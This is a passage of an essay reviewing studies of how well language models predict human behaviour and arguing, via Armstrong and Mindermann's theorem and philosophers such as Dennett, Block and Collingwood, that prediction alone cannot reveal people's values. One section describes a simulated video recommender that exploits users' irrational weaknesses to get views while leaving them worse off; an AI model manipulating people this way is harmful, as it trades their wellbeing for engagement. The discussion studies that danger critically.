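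Longer reasoning brought little or no improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length before answering, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose only about a point with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the forecasts too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. For example, a model that calculates the expected value of a gamble may mispredict someone who decides on a hunch.

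The paper also compared eight models' scores with their results on other tests. The scores had a correlation of 0.94 with a test that requires broad knowledge, but only 0.48 with competition mathematics. The sample is small, but we would expect this pattern if self-improvement were less general than the argument for better prediction assumes.

The models predict people's stated opinions better than their choices between gambles or their responses to moral dilemmas. On questions about conspiracy theories, manipulativeness and which jokes are funny, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that every answer is equally common. Hu and colleagues link these failures to post-training, which discourages a model from expressing such views and may make it worse at simulating people who hold them.

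### What post-training does to prediction

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, all written out as text. In one experiment, people see strings of letters and press one key for an English word and another for anything else. One participant correctly accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk", but also rejected "seaplane". To predict this person's responses, a model has to allow for the mistake, but knowing that "seaplane" is a word can lead it to predict the correct answer instead.

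Binz and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to what each participant actually did. They calculated the score in the same way as a base model's loss on text, so lower is better. The man in the earlier example has soup for lunch on 70 per cent of days, at random. A forecaster who gives soup a probability of 70 per cent every day has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. One who gives it 95 per cent has an average loss of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 of someone who knows nothing about the man and gives it 50 per cent. The first two forecasters are right equally often, because both name soup as the likelier lunch every day. A model therefore scores worse for being too sure of what people will do, even when it has correctly identified what they usually do.

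By this measure, newer base models in Alibaba's Qwen family predict people better than older ones. Post-training makes Qwen, Meta's Llama and the fully open Olmo models worse at it, whether the aim is to make them follow instructions, reason or process images. For the instruction-following versions of Qwen, the effect size of this decline grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, though their direction is consistent. Newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones, because the base models they started from had improved. The best predictor was a 72-billion-parameter base model from the older Qwen2.5 generation, but no base models of that size were available from the latest generations.

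Overconfidence alone can't explain why post-training makes models worse at predicting people. If post-training only made models too sure of the most likely answer, their top guess would match people's answers as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. Predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning. Base models learn from text full of human mistakes. Training them to reason rewards correct answers, so they may unlearn the mistakes they need to predict.

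*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss in conversation. The paper tests Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems. The instruction-tuned versions assigned high probability to their own sentences and much lower probability to human ones. Base models assigned nearly equal probability to both, as expected if a model's output resembles what people write.

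These findings seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who found that among models with more than ten billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions usually forecast people better than their base models. How much people disagree on a question explains part of the difference. In 13 pairs of models, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, and the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. On questions with two answers, the benefit vanished when about a quarter of people chose the less popular one, and tuning lowered the score when more did.

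The accuracy of a model's predictions also depends on how researchers elicit them. Hu and colleagues had the tuned models write out their forecasts, such as "Option A: 30%", and found this much more accurate than using the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Binz and colleagues used the probabilities instead. A tuned model may therefore be able to predict fairly well how people's answers divide, yet still give its own answer when put in a participant's place. An experiment by Kang and colleagues also suggests this. They had a base model write several possible replies and an instruction-tuned model choose among them, and this combination produced the most accurate and varied imitations of human speakers. The tuned model would have been unlikely to choose well if post-training had erased what it had learned about how people talk.

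Further training can improve prediction if prediction is its aim. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers trained on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. This training improved its predictions of people on tasks outside its training data by an effect size of 0.28, which is larger than the loss from ordinary post-training in any generation of Qwen. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions also improved on studies outside its training data. On the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, Centaur scored 8.5, which was better than its base model but well below the 16.6 of the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama. The assistant version was better at the questions on which people agree.

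Centaur shows that the loss comes from what developers train models to do, and that they could avoid it. But Centaur was trained specifically to predict people, so it doesn't show that greater intelligence improves prediction by itself. The improvement in base models is better evidence for that, because they got better at forecasting psychology experiments while learning to predict text, without being designed to do so.

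### Particular people and unfamiliar rules

Models have made much less progress in predicting individuals than in predicting averages. Knowing how the average American behaves is little help in predicting whether the woman with the promise will tend her friend's garden next year. When Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, when available, the predictions hardly changed, with effect sizes from −0.02 to 0.02. The information didn't help even in experiments on development, where age makes a real difference to behaviour. Gupta (2026) likewise reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", models that researchers set up to stand in for particular people, do not yet replicate those people's views.

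A list of traits may be the wrong information to give a model. Kang and colleagues point out that millions of people share an age, a nationality and a level of education but differ in nearly everything else. They had more success with samples of a person's own conversation. This suggests that forecasts of individuals are poor partly because the models have poor information about them, which a more intelligent model could not make up for without collecting more.

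A newcomer to a community has no such records and must learn by watching. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using some of the most recent models in any of these studies. The model controls a newcomer in a small simulated café or shop, where five to nine other agents act under a hidden rule. The rule is arbitrary, for example that everyone must leave by a particular door or queue in a zigzag, so the model can't have read about it. An agent that breaks the rule gets a red cross that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule, and the researchers design these tasks so that the shortest route always breaks it.

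Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of these trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. Several much smaller models hardly ever succeeded. Human participants succeeded in 88 per cent, but that figure includes only the best performance on each rule, so it mainly shows that the task is possible. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time, so the difficulty lay in finding the rule rather than following it.

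The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching agents behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol worked from a false rule that agents had to keep their distance from members of another group. It saw 173 moves break this rule without a penalty, but dropped the rule only after a penalty for one of its own moves contradicted it.

The other agents in this test follow scripts, while real communities have vaguer rules and subtler signs of disapproval. But predicting people in an unfamiliar place does require the skill being tested, which is learning hidden rules. GPT-4.5's good results on familiar manners don't demonstrate that skill, because its training data presumably included thousands of descriptions of weddings, buses and job interviews. Stronger models were better at learning hidden rules, so capability seems to help here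 too, though from a low starting point.

### When a model's own judgements resemble ours

In several studies of "human-like" models, researchers ask a model what it would choose, or how wrong an action is, and check how closely its answers match people's. This measures agreement rather than prediction. A model could disagree with people and still predict their answers, just as a vegetarian who runs a canteen may know how many customers will order steak. It could also agree with people on average without being able to predict what each person thinks.

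*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the characters' age, their number, whether they are people or pets, and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a model's chance of sparing someone. The distance between a model's nine results and the nine human results measures how far its preferences differ from people's.

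Larger models were closer to people. The distance was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes a model a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length were also closer, especially the small ones, although longer reasoning did not improve forecasts in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

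Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. Kirgis had 21 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample. The descriptions came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the American ratings. They put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. For instance, they would tend to be more lenient than Americans towards an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because the samples of questions and answers were small.

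Both trends can be real. None of the nine factors in the crash dilemmas concerns loyalty, so a model could come to agree with people about saving more lives while growing more tolerant of disloyal employees. The human comparison groups also differ. The Moral Machine drew volunteers from around the world, and a model could move closer to their average while moving away from the average American. Post-training might also push the models towards certain values, but Kirgis's design can't separate its effect from that of capability.

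Neither study had the models predict what people would say. To measure prediction, Kirgis would also have had to ask the models what average rating Americans would give the disloyal employee. A model that rated him 1 and forecast an average of 2.5 might be exactly right about the average while disagreeing with most Americans. It might also predict their ratings better than an older model that happened to share their view.

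### How much room is left

The broadest recent comparison, *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes both a model's own answers and something close to a forecast. It covers 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and 258 experiments on common sense, such as guessing what someone believes, assigning blame and judging which way a stack of blocks will fall. When the models answered as participants, the best accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers to text questions and 43 per cent for videos.

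By splitting the participants in half, Wu and colleagues estimated that one group's average responses could account for over 90 per cent of the variation in another's. Chance therefore explains little of the gap between models and people. A forecaster soon reaches a limit in predicting the man and his soup, but these averages contain regularities that models have yet to learn. The researchers also considered whether the models differ from people because the models are cleverer. In the 11 experiments that reported correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time and people 79 per cent. The difference was not significant, and the model resembled people more where it was more often right.

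The models came closer when Wu and colleagues had them state how people's answers would be distributed. On text questions, the best model's distance from people was 0.10, where 0 is a perfect match, and the distance between two halves of the human participants was 0.05. This measure and the match with average answers have both improved more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Among models whose size is public, larger ones did better, and newer models generally did little better than older ones of similar size.

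As models have become more capable, they have become better at forecasting how groups of people will answer, and for base models this happened without anyone aiming for it. The evidence is much weaker for individuals and for communities whose rules the models can't have read about. There is also little reason in this evidence to expect prediction to keep pace with rapid growth in other abilities. If improvement continued to depend on size, each further gain would require a model several times larger than the last. A self-improving machine might do much better by finding new ways to learn from people's behaviour, and judging by Centaur, it could start by training on their responses.

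## Why perfect prediction does not reveal what a person values

Even if a machine could predict exactly what the woman with the promise would do in any situation, it would still have to work out which values lie behind her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. The proof takes two lines, but it is harder to say whether a preference for simple explanations would help, and how people recognise one another's values every day if behaviour doesn't reveal them.

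### Values, planner and behaviour

A policy, π, lists what a person does in each situation. A reward function, R, represents her values by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner, p, represents how she turns values into behaviour, including her mistakes and biases. It takes the reward function and produces the policy, so p(R) = π. Any pair of planner and reward function that satisfies this equation is a possible explanation of her behaviour.

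A reward function describes only crudely what someone cares about. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences instead. But a fuller description of her values wouldn't remove the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the machine would have even more to work out from the same behaviour.

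The standard way of inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Researchers usually assume that the person picks the best option, or at least picks better options more often than worse ones. This assumption works badly when people repeat the same mistake. If the woman always forgets her gloves, a method that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she likes having cold hands.

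Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask what a machine could learn if it had to infer the values and the planner together. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the machine already knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. *Learning human preferences*, a blog post on the same problem, calls this kind of knowledge "black-box" and describes it as a full map that predicts a person's output in any circumstances.

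### Any values fit

A simple world has two situations, a dry day and a rainy day, and two actions, going to the garden and staying at home. The woman goes to the garden on both days, so π(dry) = go and π(rain) = go. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of situation and action.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces π. For example, R could give 1 to staying at home and −1 to going to the garden. A planner that sends her to the garden regardless of what she values would still produce the behaviour the machine observed.

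Nobody's mind works like that, but less peculiar planners cause the same problem. Perhaps the woman likes gardening on dry days and hates it in the rain, but follows routine so closely that she works out what is best on a dry day and does it every day. Her values still affect what she does, since if she disliked gardening on dry days she would stay at home in all weather. This explanation and the promise both predict that she will go in the rain, but a wet visit is something she wants if she goes because of the promise, and a mistake if she goes out of routine.

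The table gives these two explanations and three stranger ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. All five predict the same behaviour.

| Explanation | Go, dry | Stay, dry | Go, rain | Stay, rain | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Picks the highest number |
| Routine | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Finds the best action for a dry day and does it every day |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes, whatever the numbers are |
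| Values exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest number |
| Opposite values | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest number |

A helper would treat her very differently depending on which explanation it believed. If she has only a fixed habit and no values, nothing that happens is better or worse for her, so the helper would have no reason to spare the flower beds for her sake. If she values exactly what she does, she never makes a mistake, and the helper would have no reason to stop her taking the wrong bus, because taking it would be what she wanted. If she has the opposite values and always picks the worst option, the kindest thing would be to lock the garden gate.

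Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that acting cautiously does little to limit the damage a machine can do when it doesn't know R. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its loss, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the machine must either drive her to the garden or keep her at home, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it chooses wrongly, the loss is 2. If it tosses a coin, the loss is 1 on average, and no other method can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

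### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. That preference does not rule out the strange planners, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. By this measure, the degenerate explanations are among the simplest available.

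Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the woman's behaviour is a million bits long, and that a small operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, takes at most 100 bits. Any explanation must then be at least 999,900 bits long. Otherwise, a program could write out the explanation, apply its planner to its reward function, and reproduce her behaviour in fewer than a million bits. The fixed-habit explanation needs only the behaviour and a short instruction to ignore the reward function, or about 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation. The other two degenerate explanations also consist of her behaviour and a few short instructions.

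A separate problem is that any explanation, including the right one, can be reversed. Replacing R with −R, and the planner with one that first reverses the sign of its input, leaves the behaviour unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. If the right explanation is that the woman wants to keep her promise and acts fairly sensibly, an almost equally short one is that she wants to break it and goes about this as badly as possible.

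Even a few bits could matter, because the usual way of turning lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit. If reversal took ten extra bits, the reversed explanation would be about a thousand times less likely. But which explanation needs the extra bits depends on the language the program is written in. Engineers often describe a system by the quantity it minimises. In a language built around minimising, "wants the garden neglected and picks the lowest number" needs no minus signs, and the sensible explanation needs two.

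Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol and all others are extremely long, but only if they already knew the right explanation. The result holds for languages that can express the small operations briefly, as ordinary programming languages can, though nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the right explanation either, because the fixed habit runs as fast as the behaviour does. Rohin Shah, in a note on Armstrong's informal account of the argument, adds that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the other ways machine learning systems favour simple solutions.

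Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The behaviour includes only the prices people would pay, but an explanation that calls the influence a bias must also imply how much of each price was a mistake, for every person and product. People also disagree about such judgements. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Participants given a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

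This part of the case is weaker. An explanation can be complicated without being more complicated than the behaviour, which is complicated too. If the woman's brain contains something like values and something like a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour may work by combining them. The explanation that she follows a fixed habit would then be slightly longer than the true one. But the reversed explanation would still differ in length from the true one by only a few bits, and which of them was shorter would depend on the language the programs were written in. The shortest program might also have no part that corresponds to her values.

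### An older ambiguity, which more evidence can reduce

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the person's behaviour was the best possible for that person's reward function, and still found a large set of reward functions that fit. For instance, a reward function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

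Observing someone in new environments can remove much of this ambiguity, just as seeing the woman garden while the whole street was away would make it less likely that she does it to impress the neighbours. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for choosing which environments to observe. The number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations, so each doubling of the situations adds about the same small number of environments. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, still doesn't change behaviour, but neither affects which options are better.

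The rewards the machine infers depend on the planner it assumes. Suppose the woman misses some visits, going on 95 per cent of dry days and 80 per cent of rainy ones. If the machine assumes that her chance of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, it infers that the reward for going exceeds the reward for staying by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 on dry days and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 on rainy ones, which gives a measure of how much the rain puts her off. If it instead assumes that her chance is proportional to e raised to the power of minus the reward, it gets −2.94 and −1.39 from the same visits and infers that she would rather stay at home.

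When choices have later consequences, the machine must also separate what she wants now from what she is working towards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that it can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments or at two levels of patience. They too assume a planner that picks better options more often. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that combining several kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity, and that researchers commonly remove the rest by adding assumptions until only one reward function fits. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some ambiguity usually remains even with infinite data, though how much of it matters depends on what the reward function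 is for.

None of this helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their machine can already predict what the woman would do if the street were empty. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces whatever she would do.

An assumption about how people turn their values into choices can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists and machine learning researchers separately arrived at nearly the same method, which assumes that people choose rationally but that their decisions look partly random to an observer. Google applied it to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh time against safety or scenery, and improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rationality is probably a fair approximation for someone choosing a road. Rawat and Rust also discuss models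 that only summarise behaviour, without assuming that people are rational. These can make some predictions, but a government can't use them to work out whether a new tax would leave people better off, because that depends on what people want.

However, when actions vary continuously, even tiny errors in the assumed planner can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards, according to a proof cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). The researchers avoid choosing a planner by training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples for which they already know the rewards. On simulated robot tasks, the model does this about as accurately as the demonstrations permit, even when these are very poor. In place of an assumed planner, the method relies on the known rewards and on people behaving the same way later as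 they did in training. A researcher who tells a volunteer to move a block knows what the volunteer is trying to do, but nobody has a list of the woman's values to train on.

When developers use people's ratings in post-training, the algorithm also has to assume some model of how people express preferences. If that model is poor, the algorithm may misjudge what people want, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's experiments test whether researchers can improve the fit by influencing people to express their preferences as the model assumes.

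### How people manage it

Neighbours who saw the woman setting off in the rain would not suspect that she had the opposite values. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong explains this by a shared "empathy machine". Evolution equipped people to model one another as creatures like themselves, with similar aims and failings. Because everyone models others in the same way, their conclusions tend to agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must rely on assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as acting sensibly "normative assumptions".

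Armstrong goes further and holds that a person's preferences are not a fact about the world, only an interpretation that others choose to make. He imagines a superintelligence that predicts people perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational, and he adds, "It would not be wrong." The theorem doesn't show that there is no fact about preferences. The woman's behaviour might fail to determine what she values even though there is a fact about it, just as a round shadow can come from a ball or a disc even though the object has a definite shape.

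Obvious assumptions can rule out some explanations of a person's behaviour, but Armstrong argues that a great many others remain. A commenter on his informal account describes going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. Stabbing oneself was also possible, so anyone who made the sandwich while always picking the worst option would have to want the stabbing more. One such example seems enough to dismiss the opposite values. Armstrong agrees that any particular bad explanation is easy to reject, but replies that ruling them all out would amount to writing down the right answer by hand. The garden example supports him, because assuming that the woman is right more often than not rules out the opposite values but leaves both the promise and the routine, and a helper is much more likely to choose wrongly between those two.

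Machines that learn from human writing may learn the assumptions without anyone listing them. People often write about one another's aims and mistakes. A novelist explains that a man proposed because he was lonely, and a smoker tells a forum that she wanted to stop and couldn't. A model that learns to predict such text also learns how people usually separate what someone wanted from what went wrong. In principle, a perfect predictor of everyone's behaviour could predict how each person would answer if asked why the woman goes to the garden. It could predict that most would mention the promise, without solving for p and R.

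The theorem still applies to this reply, since a machine can predict people's verdicts without treating them as correct, just as a historian can predict whom a seventeenth-century village would have called a witch. But the reply makes the missing assumption much shorter. Someone has to give the machine an instruction such as "go by what people would conclude on reflection", rather than a catalogue of human biases. A machine that predicts people better can follow that instruction better, so if someone supplied it, progress in prediction could provide most of what is still needed to identify values.

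If a machine were told to defer to people's conclusions about their own values, someone would have to decide whose conclusions count, and after how much reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their values change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. A machine that always deferred to people's conclusions would also repeat any mistake that everybody makes.

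### Asking her, and looking inside her head

A machine with perfect knowledge of the woman's behaviour can already predict what she would say if asked why she goes, and the theorem covers her words as well as her visits. An answer such as "I promised her" is evidence about her values only if she is honest and understands her own motives. These are assumptions about the planner, though sensible ones for most people most of the time.

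Words and choices can also conflict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that language models express in elicitation tasks with the choices they make in games. The models expressed more concern for others and for the environment than their choices reflected. Estimating preferences and decision-making together predicted choices better on most measures than assuming nearly perfect planning. Better prediction can therefore favour one planner over another, but only among the planners someone has already decided to consider. The paper also warns that a player's false expectations can be mistaken for preferences. For example, a player who refuses to cooperate may be selfish, or may wrongly expect the others to cheat.

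Regret is more informative, because it shows which of her actions the woman counts as mistakes. If she stayed at home one wet Thursday and was miserable about it for days, that would favour the promise explanation over the routine one, which implies that she wanted to stay in. But people regret sensible bets that lost, and some feel guilty about breaking rules they no longer believe in. Even with a complete record of her tears and apologies, the machine could not determine which regrets are evidence of her values.

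Brain data can reveal things that behaviour doesn't, because two brains can produce the same behaviour in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given her cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think his confidence suggests that he will. Calling makes sense in both cases, although the motives are opposite. If we could read the procedure in her brain, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

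The theorem concerns behaviour, so it doesn't cover evidence of this kind. But such evidence helps only if we know what the parts of the procedure mean, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Armstrong gives an example in which even the complete program isn't enough. A simple agent presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another until somebody flips it back. The switch may force the agent to act against its wishes, free it from a constraint, or change what it enjoys. All three descriptions fit the program, and there is nothing more to discover about the agent. A human brain contains far more detail, so some descriptions would fit it much more naturally than others. Scientists could also learn which brain activity accompanies remembering a promise by scanning many people and asking what they were thinking about, but this would rely on those people's honesty and self-knowledge.

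### The danger of learning people's weaknesses first

A machine that knew both a person's behaviour (π) and how their values lead to that behaviour (p) could usually work out the values (R). *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) nevertheless argues against studying people's biases first and then subtracting them from their behaviour. A machine that knows only people's weaknesses can get its way by exploiting them, whereas one that knows what people want has to offer them some of it.

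They illustrate the point with a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five are tricks that exploit irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. Let A be the squared distance between the video's first five features and the user's preferences, and B the squared distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user watches to the end is e^(−(A + B)). The value of watching is 10 − 100A, where 0 is the value of doing something else, so the tricks don't affect it.

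For example, a video with A = 0.05 and B = 0.7 has a 47 per cent chance of holding the user and is worth 5. The system instead recommends a video with A = 0.15 and B = 0.1, which has a 78 per cent chance of holding the user but is worth −5.

In a simulation of 150 users, a system with complete information about them got its video watched about 77 per cent of the time but left them worse off, at an average of −2.4. A system that always chose the video they would like best got it watched only 46 per cent of the time, but its users averaged about +3. Among the systems designed to get views, the one that started with only users' preferences did the least harm, though it did more as it learned their weaknesses. The system that started with their weaknesses did the most harm at first, but this fell as it learned their preferences.

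Gorman and Armstrong built the main result into the model by assuming that the tricks make people watch but are worth nothing to them, so the simulation can't show how often real systems behave this way. It does show that the same knowledge of people can serve or harm them, depending on the machine's goal, and that the order in which a machine acquires that knowledge can matter. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly, from data in which people have labelled some things as good, bad or mistaken. Those labels supply the normative assumptions, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. But they also point out that a machine gets better at predicting people as it learns what they value. Even the safer order therefore gives the machine more power over people before its builders have finished teaching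 it what to do with that power.

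## Predicting people without understanding their reasons

Suppose a machine predicts everything the woman with the garden will do, and someone has given it the assumptions it needs to identify her value as keeping a promise. It may still be unable to explain why a promise to a dead friend should matter, or what would release her from it. Two thought experiments from 1981 describe perfect predictors with a similar gap, one that works from physics alone and one that looks up its answers in a table.

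### Martians who need only physics

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a forecaster works out what follows from the thing's physical make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the forecaster assumes that the thing will work as designed, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the forecaster treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People routinely take this stance towards one another, for example when they expect a woman who has promised to go somewhere on Thursday to go because she knows what day it is and wants to keep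 her promise.

Dennett borrows from Robert Nozick the idea of Martians who never need the intentional stance. They are such good physicists that they can follow Wall Street particle by particle and predict, days in advance, which ink marks will appear on the tape reporting the closing Dow Jones average.

On a Thursday, these Martians could predict the path of every molecule in the woman's body from her front door to the flower beds. If someone asked where she was going, the Martians could predict the vibrations in the air when she answered "I promised her", without knowing that the vibrations were words. Nothing in their calculations would correspond to a friend or a promise. They could work out where her body would be after the house was sold, but not whether the sale had released her from her promise.

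### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can converse by typing for an hour. Programmers first list every possible typed conversation of that length in which one party's replies make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. The programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, working them out from a psychological theory of her.

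If the programmers made the list for the woman with the garden, the machine would give her answer to anything anyone typed. If someone asked whether selling the house would release her from her promise, it might print a thoughtful reply about what her friend had wanted. But it would find that reply by matching strings of letters, as it would find her opinion of the weather, and nothing inside it would connect the answer with the promise. Block thinks such a machine is about as intelligent as a toaster. He credits the programmers with the intelligence in its replies, and he thinks the machine would be no more intelligent if the same list had come about by accident.

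Block estimates that the list would hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. But he argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

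### Causes and reasons

Philosophers of history described what these predictors lack long before computers existed. According to *Dilthey on the human sciences* (2011), the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey held that natural science explains physical events by their causes, while the human sciences must understand meaningful actions, much as a reader interprets a text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* dates the contrast to 1894 and adds that he thought explaining took only the intellect, while understanding drew on all the powers of the mind.

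The philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood distinguished the outside of an action from its inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) gives his example of Caesar crossing the Rubicon, where the outside is some men passing over a river and the inside is a general defying a law of the Republic. A chemist who asks why a piece of litmus paper turned pink wants to know when litmus paper turns pink, but a historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what thought led Brutus to do it. The entry also describes an observer who has noticed that crowds in Rome cheer whenever white smoke rises from the Sistine Chapel. The observer can predict the cheering, but won't understand it without learning that the smoke announces a new pope.

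Peter Winch, who applied this line of thought to the social sciences in the 1950s, remarked that a person could know how probable each Chinese word was and still not understand Chinese. A base model also learns word probabilities, but they depend on all the earlier text, and getting them right may take much more than Winch had in mind.

Others have denied that the two kinds of explanation differ in principle. John Stuart Mill thought psychology was a natural science, though an inexact one like the study of tides. In 1942 Carl Hempel argued that historians rely on general laws even when they don't mention them. William Dray, drawing on Collingwood, replied that a cause happens before its effect, while a reason is the logical ground of an action, the thought that makes sense of it.

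For Collingwood, the two explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions. The woman may leave the house on Thursdays both because her alarm rings at nine and because she promised. Her thought of the promise may itself be one of the causes of her leaving. But somebody could know that this thought reliably comes before a visit without knowing why it counts in favour of going.

A historian can understand a reason without accepting it, just as the anthropologist can who sees no merit in the taboo. Collingwood describes a man who finds it hard to cross the mountains because he is afraid of the devils in them. A historian who doesn't believe in devils can still say which routes the man would consider safe.

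### How people came to value promises

An evolutionary account of the woman's value might be that people who kept their word found more partners to hunt and trade with, left more descendants, and passed on a tendency to feel bound by promises. A neuroscientist might add which circuits become active when she thinks of staying at home. Both accounts could be true, but neither includes her own reason to keep the promise, which is that her friend relied on it.

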